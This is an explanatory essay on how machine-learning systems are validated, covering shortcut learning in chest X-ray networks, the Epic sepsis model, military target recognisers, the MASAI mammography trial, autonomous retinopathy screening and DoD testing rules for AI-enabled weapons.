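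Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885), and the lack of a significant drop there for the two single-hospital networks is only weak evidence that their accuracy held up. The labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports labelled the rest, and it counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% probably comes from this difference in labelling, though many Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to be moved to the radiology department.

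Building a network for a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. The two departments used different makes of machine, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could also use the differences between the two departments' images as a shortcut.

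### COVID-19 and the left-right marker

During the first year of the pandemic, researchers built thousands of models to recognise COVID-19 on chest scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many developers took their positive and negative cases from different places. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model, with many variations, using 408 positive images that others had collected from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. This is the most extreme form of the pneumonia problem, because every image from one source had the disease and no image from the other did.

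DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, with both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain, and expected it to be better. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

A patient can test positive for the virus and have clear lungs, and the journal pictures probably showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones. To test whether this explained the drop, the group counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop remained, as it did with simpler models.

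In the most direct experiment, the group swapped the left-right markers of one positive and one negative image, which differed in style between the sources. The model's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. The size of the increase means little because this was a single pair of images, but swapping the markers changed nothing about the patient's lungs.

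External validation revealed this shortcut because other hospitals use different markers, but some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network can use it and still pass external validation. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, because many of the NIH images labelled with it also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that has learned to find tubes might do well on archives from many countries and still miss pneumothorax in emergency patients who do not yet have a tube.

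Better data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks to search four COVID-19 X-ray collections for shortcuts. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave's group got its positive Spanish images from one of those three, BIMCV. Its negatives came from a different collection, and combining the two probably created the shortcuts.

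A network's score can fall even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution. The periods covered by the two sets overlapped, but the second ran almost a year longer. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

### The Epic sepsis model

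Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from the patient's record, rather than a neural network. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, reports that the model learned those weights from 405,000 patient encounters. Because it learned from data, a hospital deciding whether to rely on it faces the same questions as it would with a neural network.

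Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis prediction model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

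The main reason for the gap was the reference label. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan group instead used clinical criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the group, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. The difference is large for a hospital, because an early warning has little value if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

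The model may also have been detecting doctors' suspicions, since an order for a test or a drug is a sign that somebody is worried. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that gave the model only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. On those data, it did no better than chance. The large sample of 405,000 encounters made the earlier performance estimate precise, but that estimate measured how well the model agreed with billing records and doctors' actions.

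Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees (again not a neural network), and its accuracy has held up better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
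| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the developer's figures. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The second version also kept most of its performance when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

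A threshold of 14 in Michigan catches the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so if Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Each site had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so the study can't show how well an untuned copy would perform. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against trusting the scores in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

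The results also depend on whether each patient or each score is counted. The AUCs in the table use one score per patient, the highest before sepsis began. But the software issues a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with all of them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays both ways. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by individual score, and the share of alarms that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%. Counting by patient suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay, while counting by score is more relevant if every high score sets off an alarm.

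Hospitals have been slow to act on the external tests. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 health care organisations still had the first version, although 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Target recognisers

The best-known military example comes from a general's remarks, not a published study. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One). The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" although its confidence in its answers was 90%, and he blamed the training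 data.

This looks like the same failure as in the hospitals, with a new viewpoint instead of a new X-ray machine. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which of them mattered. He also didn't give the number of images or explain what he meant by accurate, and the second omission is serious. In the Indiana test above, the third pneumonia network was right about only 24% of the images, yet it detected 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases, because nearly all its errors were false alarms. A target recogniser that is right 25% of the time might be missing most missiles or reporting many that aren't there, and a commander would need to know which. The gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence is a failure of calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

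Armed forces also find it harder than hospitals to collect better data. As the Defense One article points out, anyone can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce and tend to come from the few angles available to satellites and drones. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, but a network may learn some quirk of these images that real ones lack.

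Maven is the Pentagon's system for combining satellite, drone and radar data and picking out possible targets. It is a decision-support system, so a person should review its labels before any strike. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures, too, count missed targets and false ones together. They are poor evidence of how Maven performs now, because they are old and the system is under constant development, although Air Force Times still relied on them in 2026 when it covered Maven's role in the war with Iran. The drop in bad conditions is more informative than the average, because an enemy can wait for bad weather.

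Camouflage can also reduce accuracy. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same newspaper that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in large offensives against targets in the open. This is one manufacturer's impression, but the enemy will change its camouflage after developers have finished collecting images, so no archive of past images can settle how well a system will find future targets.

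### The network that learned the weather

People often illustrate these failures with a story about tanks. The US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it classified every photograph correctly, including ones it had never seen. Then it failed completely on a new set. Somebody noticed that all the tank pictures were from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

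The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern, collects dozens of versions and finds no original source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. The earliest printed version Gwern found, from 1992, already calls the story a legend.

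In a real project in the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a simple network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting, after a talk at about that time, that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern guesses that this was Kanal's project, and that people later retold Fredkin's suggestion as a finding.

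Gwern also thinks that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely even out the brightness of images, and they usually start from a network that has already learned to recognise shapes in a million ordinary photographs. Gwern concludes that a modern network is very unlikely to fail in exactly this way and still reach the field. That may be true of brightness, but the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks had also started from ordinary photographs, and they still learned shortcuts from cues such as hospital markers. These cases are better warnings than the tank story because the researchers published their data and methods.

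### What a good score justifies

A high score on held-out cases shows that the network has found a pattern that predicts the label among patients like those in the archive. A similar score at several outside hospitals makes it less likely that the pattern is a local quirk. Researchers can strengthen both tests. DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study contribute patients with and without the disease, and that clinicians help look for possible shortcuts before training starts. Smith and colleagues, writing about high-risk systems in general, want assessors to compare the training data statistically with samples from the place of use, and to check that the split between training and test data accounts for time and location.

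Tests on stored data cannot show what happens when people act on the output, however, because the doctors in the stored cases made their decisions without the network and the enemy in the stored images was not trying to fool it. A bad result is therefore more decisive than a good one. If a model fails on stored cases from the hospital that wants to buy it, the hospital can reject it at little cost and no risk to patients. If it passes, the sensible next step is to run it on new patients as they arrive, at first without showing anyone the scores, and then in a prospective trial. The equivalent for a target recogniser is a test range with real sensors and people trying to hide.

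## Trials in working clinics

In a prospective trial, researchers state in advance what they will measure, enrol patients as they arrive, and let doctors act on the network's output. This exposes problems that don't appear in archived data, such as software that crashes, staff who take poor pictures, and doctors who dismiss correct warnings. If the researchers follow the patients for long enough, they can also find out whether the network helped them.

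### One radiologist or two

The most thorough trial so far is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which tested Transpara, the network from the German and Danish studies, in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the network's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

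In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that one radiologist read each examination with a score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the network also marked suspicious regions, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the images without them. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores had an extra flag, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

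A random number generator assigned each woman to a group after her X-ray, so the groups should differ only by chance in age, breast density or the number of hidden cancers. If their results differ by more than chance can explain, the way of reading must be the cause. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, and this may have affected how carefully they read. The radiologists rolled a die before each session so that they could not choose a group.

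The software failed to process 342 examinations in the network group, and those women received standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, still counted them in the network group. This is the right choice because the software will also fail to process some examinations in hospitals that buy it.

### What the trial set out to show

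The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment (or within two years). Some were visible on the earlier mammogram and some grew afterwards. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that these cancers are typically more aggressive, so their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

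MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. According to *Less Isn't Simple*, an article on radiotherapy trials, researchers typically use this design when they want to give patients less treatment without losing much benefit. The MASAI researchers wanted to reduce the amount of reading radiologists did.

Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the possible harm against the reduction in radiologists' reading. This was a judgement, and a woman attending screening might have chosen a smaller margin than a hospital short of radiologists. To test the network against the margin, researchers divide the interval cancer rate in the network group by the rate in the control group and calculate a 95% confidence interval for this ratio. The network is shown to be non-inferior if the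 whole confidence interval is below 1.2, and better if it is all below 1.

Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026) published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines it with earlier counts from Hernström's group.

| | With the network | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
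| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

### The 12% reduction

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just below 1.2, so the trial established non-inferiority, but it would not have done so with a margin of 15%.

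A ratio of 0.88 also means that the network group had 12% fewer interval cancers, the figure reported in headlines. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces text from *The Lancet*, states that AI support reduces diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. ScreenPoint Medical, the manufacturer, announced the same figure in *MASAI RCT* (2026), and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases".

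The trial does not establish such a reduction. The confidence interval, from 0.65 to 1.18, is compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers, no change, or 18% more. If the network made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. There were 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether the network caused the difference.

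Settling the matter would take a much larger trial. For two equal groups, a standard approximation gives the number of interval cancers needed for an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction:

*4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.88)² ≈ 1,900*

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. MASAI had 175 interval cancers, and reaching 1,900 at its rates would require more than a million women. England's EDITH trial comes closer to that size. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and take three years.

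Non-inferiority is still a valuable result. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the trial makes it unlikely that this led to more than a small number of additional interval cancers. For a programme that can't find enough radiologists, this may be reason enough to adopt the network.

### The extra cancers

The increase in cancers found at screening is much more certain. The detection rate was 29% higher in the network group, with a 95% interval from 9% to 51%. The rate of false alarms was practically the same in both groups.

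Sensitivity was also significantly higher with the network, although interval cancers did not clearly fall. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 338 out of 420 with the network and 262 out of 355 without it. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 78.4% with the network, a gain about two-thirds as large as the actual one.

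Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. With the network, doctors found 76 more at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without it. Some would have appeared later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble. Finding and treating such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the patient.

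Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer. This is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. The next rounds of screening would provide better evidence, because if the network mostly found cancers early, fewer should turn up later in the same women. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

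Stored data had suggested a larger effect on interval cancers than the one measured in MASAI. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Of the 200 women who later had an interval cancer, 90 (45%) received a score of 10. Preventing 45% of interval cancers would exceed even the most favourable end of MASAI's interval, but a high score does not help a woman if the radiologist looks at the marked region and sees nothing suspicious. About 5,300 women in MASAI's network group would have had a score of 10, and radiologists called back only 1,110 women from the whole group.

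The result also comes from one combination of network, rule and staff. All the readings took place at one centre, on images from one make of X-ray machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. MASAI did not test giving a clinic's single readings to a junior radiologist.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

At least one radiologist looked at every woman's images in MASAI, but IDx-DR gives its result without a doctor reading the image. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and a program checks that the pictures are good enough. Detectors, most of them neural networks, then pick out small bleeds and other signs of damage, and another learned algorithm combines their outputs into a single result.

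In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before the trial began, the developers froze the software and the researchers set targets of above 85% for sensitivity and above 82.5% for specificity. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin produced the reference labels by grading wider, three-dimensional pictures taken by professional photographers.

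The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Adjusted for how the researchers recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Both estimates exceeded their targets, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could well be below the 85% target. The system could not give a result for another 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease, because their pictures were too poor.

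An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same flat pictures that the system received, so disease that those pictures didn't show could not count as a miss. In the trial, experienced photographers took the reference pictures, which were generally of higher quality than those the system received from clinic staff with four hours of training. The laboratory cases were also a more selected group than patients who came to a clinic.

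This trial measured only accuracy. It had no control group and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. The argument for accepting this evidence is that doctors already have good evidence that early detection of retinopathy prevents blindness, so patients should benefit if the system finds the same disease at the same stage and they then get treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues note that such evidence is lacking for glaucoma, which they did not design the trial to test for. The argument is also weaker for the extra cancers found in MASAI, because two radiologists would have missed them and the benefit of treating them could differ.

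Even for retinopathy, an accurate test helps only the people who take it, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a later randomised trial, an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%.

### When help does not help

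Access to an accurate program does not always make doctors' diagnoses more accurate. The clearest example in Sánchez's review is a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. Doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a test of the model alone would have suggested a much larger benefit to doctors.

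Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but a stronger model does not solve the problem if doctors override its correct answers. More recent results also look modest. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis in which language models improved diagnostic accuracy by much less than their promoters suggest. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) covers another trial, in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate. Saving time is worthwhile if accuracy stays the same, but to show that it does, researchers need a margin, as in MASAI, because a small trial can easily miss a change in accuracy.

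Programs that point things out in images have done better. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths on the live video during a colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small. Neither this trial nor a similar one with 1,058 patients measured how many people later developed bowel cancer or died of it, so the benefit to patients remains an inference. (Sánchez also reports early evidence that doctors who get used to such software find fewer adenomas without it.)

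### Language models and real patients

Two studies from October 2026 show that language models have become much better at diagnosis, but that little of the testing has involved patients. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of medical experts that works towards a diagnosis step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost. But *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that this was a controlled simulation. The study is strong evidence that the system can solve hard cases when it has the facts, but in a clinic those facts also have to be gathered from people who forget symptoms or describe them badly.

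Google tested a chatbot on 98 patients of a Boston clinic, who talked to it up to five days before their appointments while doctors watched each conversation live. In more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to up to six conversations.

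By the rule of three, 98 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a chatbot that talked to a million patients would need to be stopped about 30,000 times, and a doctor would not be watching each time. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than if they had filled in a form or waited for the doctor. It is a sensible first step, but it justifies a larger trial with a control group more than it does unsupervised use.

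### Three devices out of 1,357

Trials as large as MASAI are very rare. In a review for *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
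| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes are those that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or a return to hospital. Lunde blames financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals, and approval routes based on a new device's similarity to an older one.

The search probably missed some trials, such as those in registries outside the US or those whose records do not name the product. But even if ten times as many devices had evidence on outcomes, they would still make up only about 2% of the total.

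One reply is that most of these devices do not need such a trial. Software that sharpens a scan or measures a heart chamber affects a patient's survival only indirectly, and a doctor can often see its mistakes. Outcome trials are also very expensive. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women but was too small to confirm a 12% change in interval cancers, and deaths would take longer to count. If regulators required a trial of that size for every measuring tool, hospitals would have few new tools and patients might be worse off.

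This is a reasonable defence of many devices on the list, so the 0.2% figure overstates the problem. The defence does not cover software that removes a human check, as MASAI's rule did for about nine-tenths of the women in the network group, or software that finds disease doctors would otherwise have left untreated. In those cases the benefit is uncertain even if the software is accurate. A hospital should also be wary of calling a tool low-risk because a doctor will catch its mistakes, unless someone has tested whether doctors do.

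### The version in the trial

MASAI tested Transpara 1.7. The trial's main result appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined. By then, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for about a year.

Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on their Norwegian examinations. The newer one was better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.908. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, 58 of those 737 cancers would have gone to two readers instead of one, and 11 to one reader instead of two. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it, so the two versions flagged almost the same number of women, but not all the same women.

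Version 2.1 also gave a score of 10 to more of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, 963 compared with 774 for version 1.7. In a clinic where radiologists take the score seriously, this might lead to more false alarms, or the radiologists might learn to discount the score. Stored images cannot show which would happen. Version 2.1 would probably do at least as well as 1.7 in a trial like MASAI, but this prediction rests on stored data, which had suggested a larger effect on interval cancers than the trial found.

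Accuracy trials are small enough to repeat. The makers of IDx-DR ran a new prospective study at eight clinics when they produced a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that recruitment took nine months. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a rival system in three prospective studies with just over 1,200 patients in total. A developer can plausibly run trials of this size for each major version, but nobody is likely to repeat a trial of 100,000 women each time the software changes.

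## Field and live-fire tests of weapons

Armed forces test a weapon in stages, starting with stored data and simulations and ending on firing ranges. The last stages resemble a clinical trial because ordinary users operate the finished system. However, they are far smaller than a trial like MASAI, and they can't be run in a real battle, which would be the nearest equivalent to testing on real patients.

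### Five stages

An imaginary gun turret uses a neural network to spot small drones in the camera image and ordinary geometry to aim the gun. A soldier gives permission to fire.

In the component test, engineers run the network alone on stored images and count its errors. This is the cheapest stage and the only one where they can practically run hundreds of thousands of trials on real images, but it has all the weaknesses of stored data described earlier. It can also miss the effects of later changes, such as compressing the network to fit the turret's small computer.

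The engineers then put the network into a simulation of the turret, the drones and the landscape, where they can try swarms, fog and broken sensors without endangering anyone. A simulation can also show how small errors build up. For example, a label that switches back and forth between "bird" and "drone" might make the gun lose its target, even if the error looks harmless in a list of test images.

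Developmental testing uses real hardware. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes it as testing by contractors and the government to get feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. For the turret, engineers would learn whether recoil blurs the camera image or the network takes too long to follow a fast drone.

Before full-rate production, government testers run an operational test to assess how well the system works in realistic conditions. Soldiers operate the turret instead of the engineers who built it, so the test can show whether soldiers approve wrong labels without looking or switch the system off because it gives too many false alarms.

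In the US, live-fire testing covers only lethality (how well the weapon destroys its target) and survivability (how well it withstands attack). It could show whether the network still detects drones after a fragment has cracked the lens, but it reveals little about whether the network selects the right targets.

In practice the stages overlap, and testers increasingly share data between them. Testers use special methods for the learned part of a weapon and familiar methods for its hand-written code, though both go through the same stages. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls AI made of human-written procedures "just software" from a tester's point of view.

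### What testers have to measure

The main US rules for the later stages are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Besides the usual training, validation and test sets, it requires an independent test set that shares no items with the others and that the developers never see. This set must contain familiar cases, new kinds of cases and some faulty inputs. It should also grow over time, because developers who are repeatedly told their results on a fixed set will gradually fit their model to it.

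Test plans must include accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are right, precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Accuracy and precision both depend on how common the targets are. In the earlier air-defence example, with 10 hostile objects among 10,000 tracks, a program that called everything harmless would be 99.9% accurate. The classifier in that example had a precision of only 9%, but its precision would be 99% if half the objects in the test set were hostile.

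The Department of Defense manual also requires testers to assess whether the crew can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it can handle, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI, such as evasion (deceiving the model with altered inputs) and poisoning (tampering with its training data). After deployment, testers must support monitoring that detects drift in the incoming data and lets the crew return to an earlier version of the model. Test plans for weapons that fall under DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, must also meet that directive.

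These requirements are demanding, but the manual sets no general pass mark, and each programme defines the performance it needs. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover a drone that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error or a language model that recommends targets.

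Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing. The February guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, explains why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input, and the models have too many parameters to test every setting. As a result, testers have trouble generalising from tested cases to untested ones.

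The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), appeared in September and covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, whether they use machine learning or complex hand-written rules. It excludes decision aids that only advise people. The guidebook says these machines shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It recommends repeated testing, deliberate attacks and extensive simulation, but says that measures of how well people and machines work together are not yet mature.

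The manual is policy, while the guidebooks offer advice that programmes are generally free to ignore. But in March 2026 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which wrote the manual, announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it and its partners would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals. The requirements above are best read as the Pentagon's approach in 2024 and 2025, parts of which may since have changed.

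### Six conditions and 729 combinations

Suppose six conditions affect the turret, and each has three levels. Distance can be near, medium or far, light can be day, dusk or night, and so on. The number of combinations is

*3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁶ = 729*

Testing each combination five times would take 3,645 firings, or six months at 20 a day with no days off. Even then, five firings without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% for that combination.

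A pairwise design needs fewer runs because it tests every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Six conditions make 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 135 pairs of levels to cover. Each run covers 15 of them, and the following 13 runs cover all 135.

| Run | Distance | Light | Weather | Background | Drone's speed | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
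| 1 | near | dusk | clear | trees | slow | full |
| 2 | far | day | clear | trees | slow | partial |
| 3 | medium | night | fog | trees | slow | partial |
| 4 | medium | dusk | rain | open | slow | partial |
| 5 | medium | dusk | clear | buildings | hovering | partial |
| 6 | medium | dusk | clear | trees | fast | none |
| 7 | near | night | rain | buildings | fast | partial |
| 8 | medium | day | rain | buildings | fast | full |
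| 9 | far | dusk | fog | buildings | fast | full |
| 10 | far | night | clear | open | fast | full |
| 11 | far | night | rain | trees | hovering | full |
| 12 | far | night | rain | buildings | slow | none |
| 13 | near | day | fog | open | hovering | none |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their levels. Fog, for example, appears with day, dusk and night, and with near, medium and far. A less regular arrangement can do the same in 12 runs.

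The 13 runs include only 248 of the 540 possible combinations of three conditions. No run has a distant drone at night in fog, although each pair of those conditions appears in the table (runs 3, 9 and 10). If the network fails only when distance, darkness and fog combine, the turret will pass all 13 runs but fail in 27 of the 729 possible combinations of all six conditions. Covering every combination of three would take at least 27 runs, because any three conditions alone have 27 combinations.

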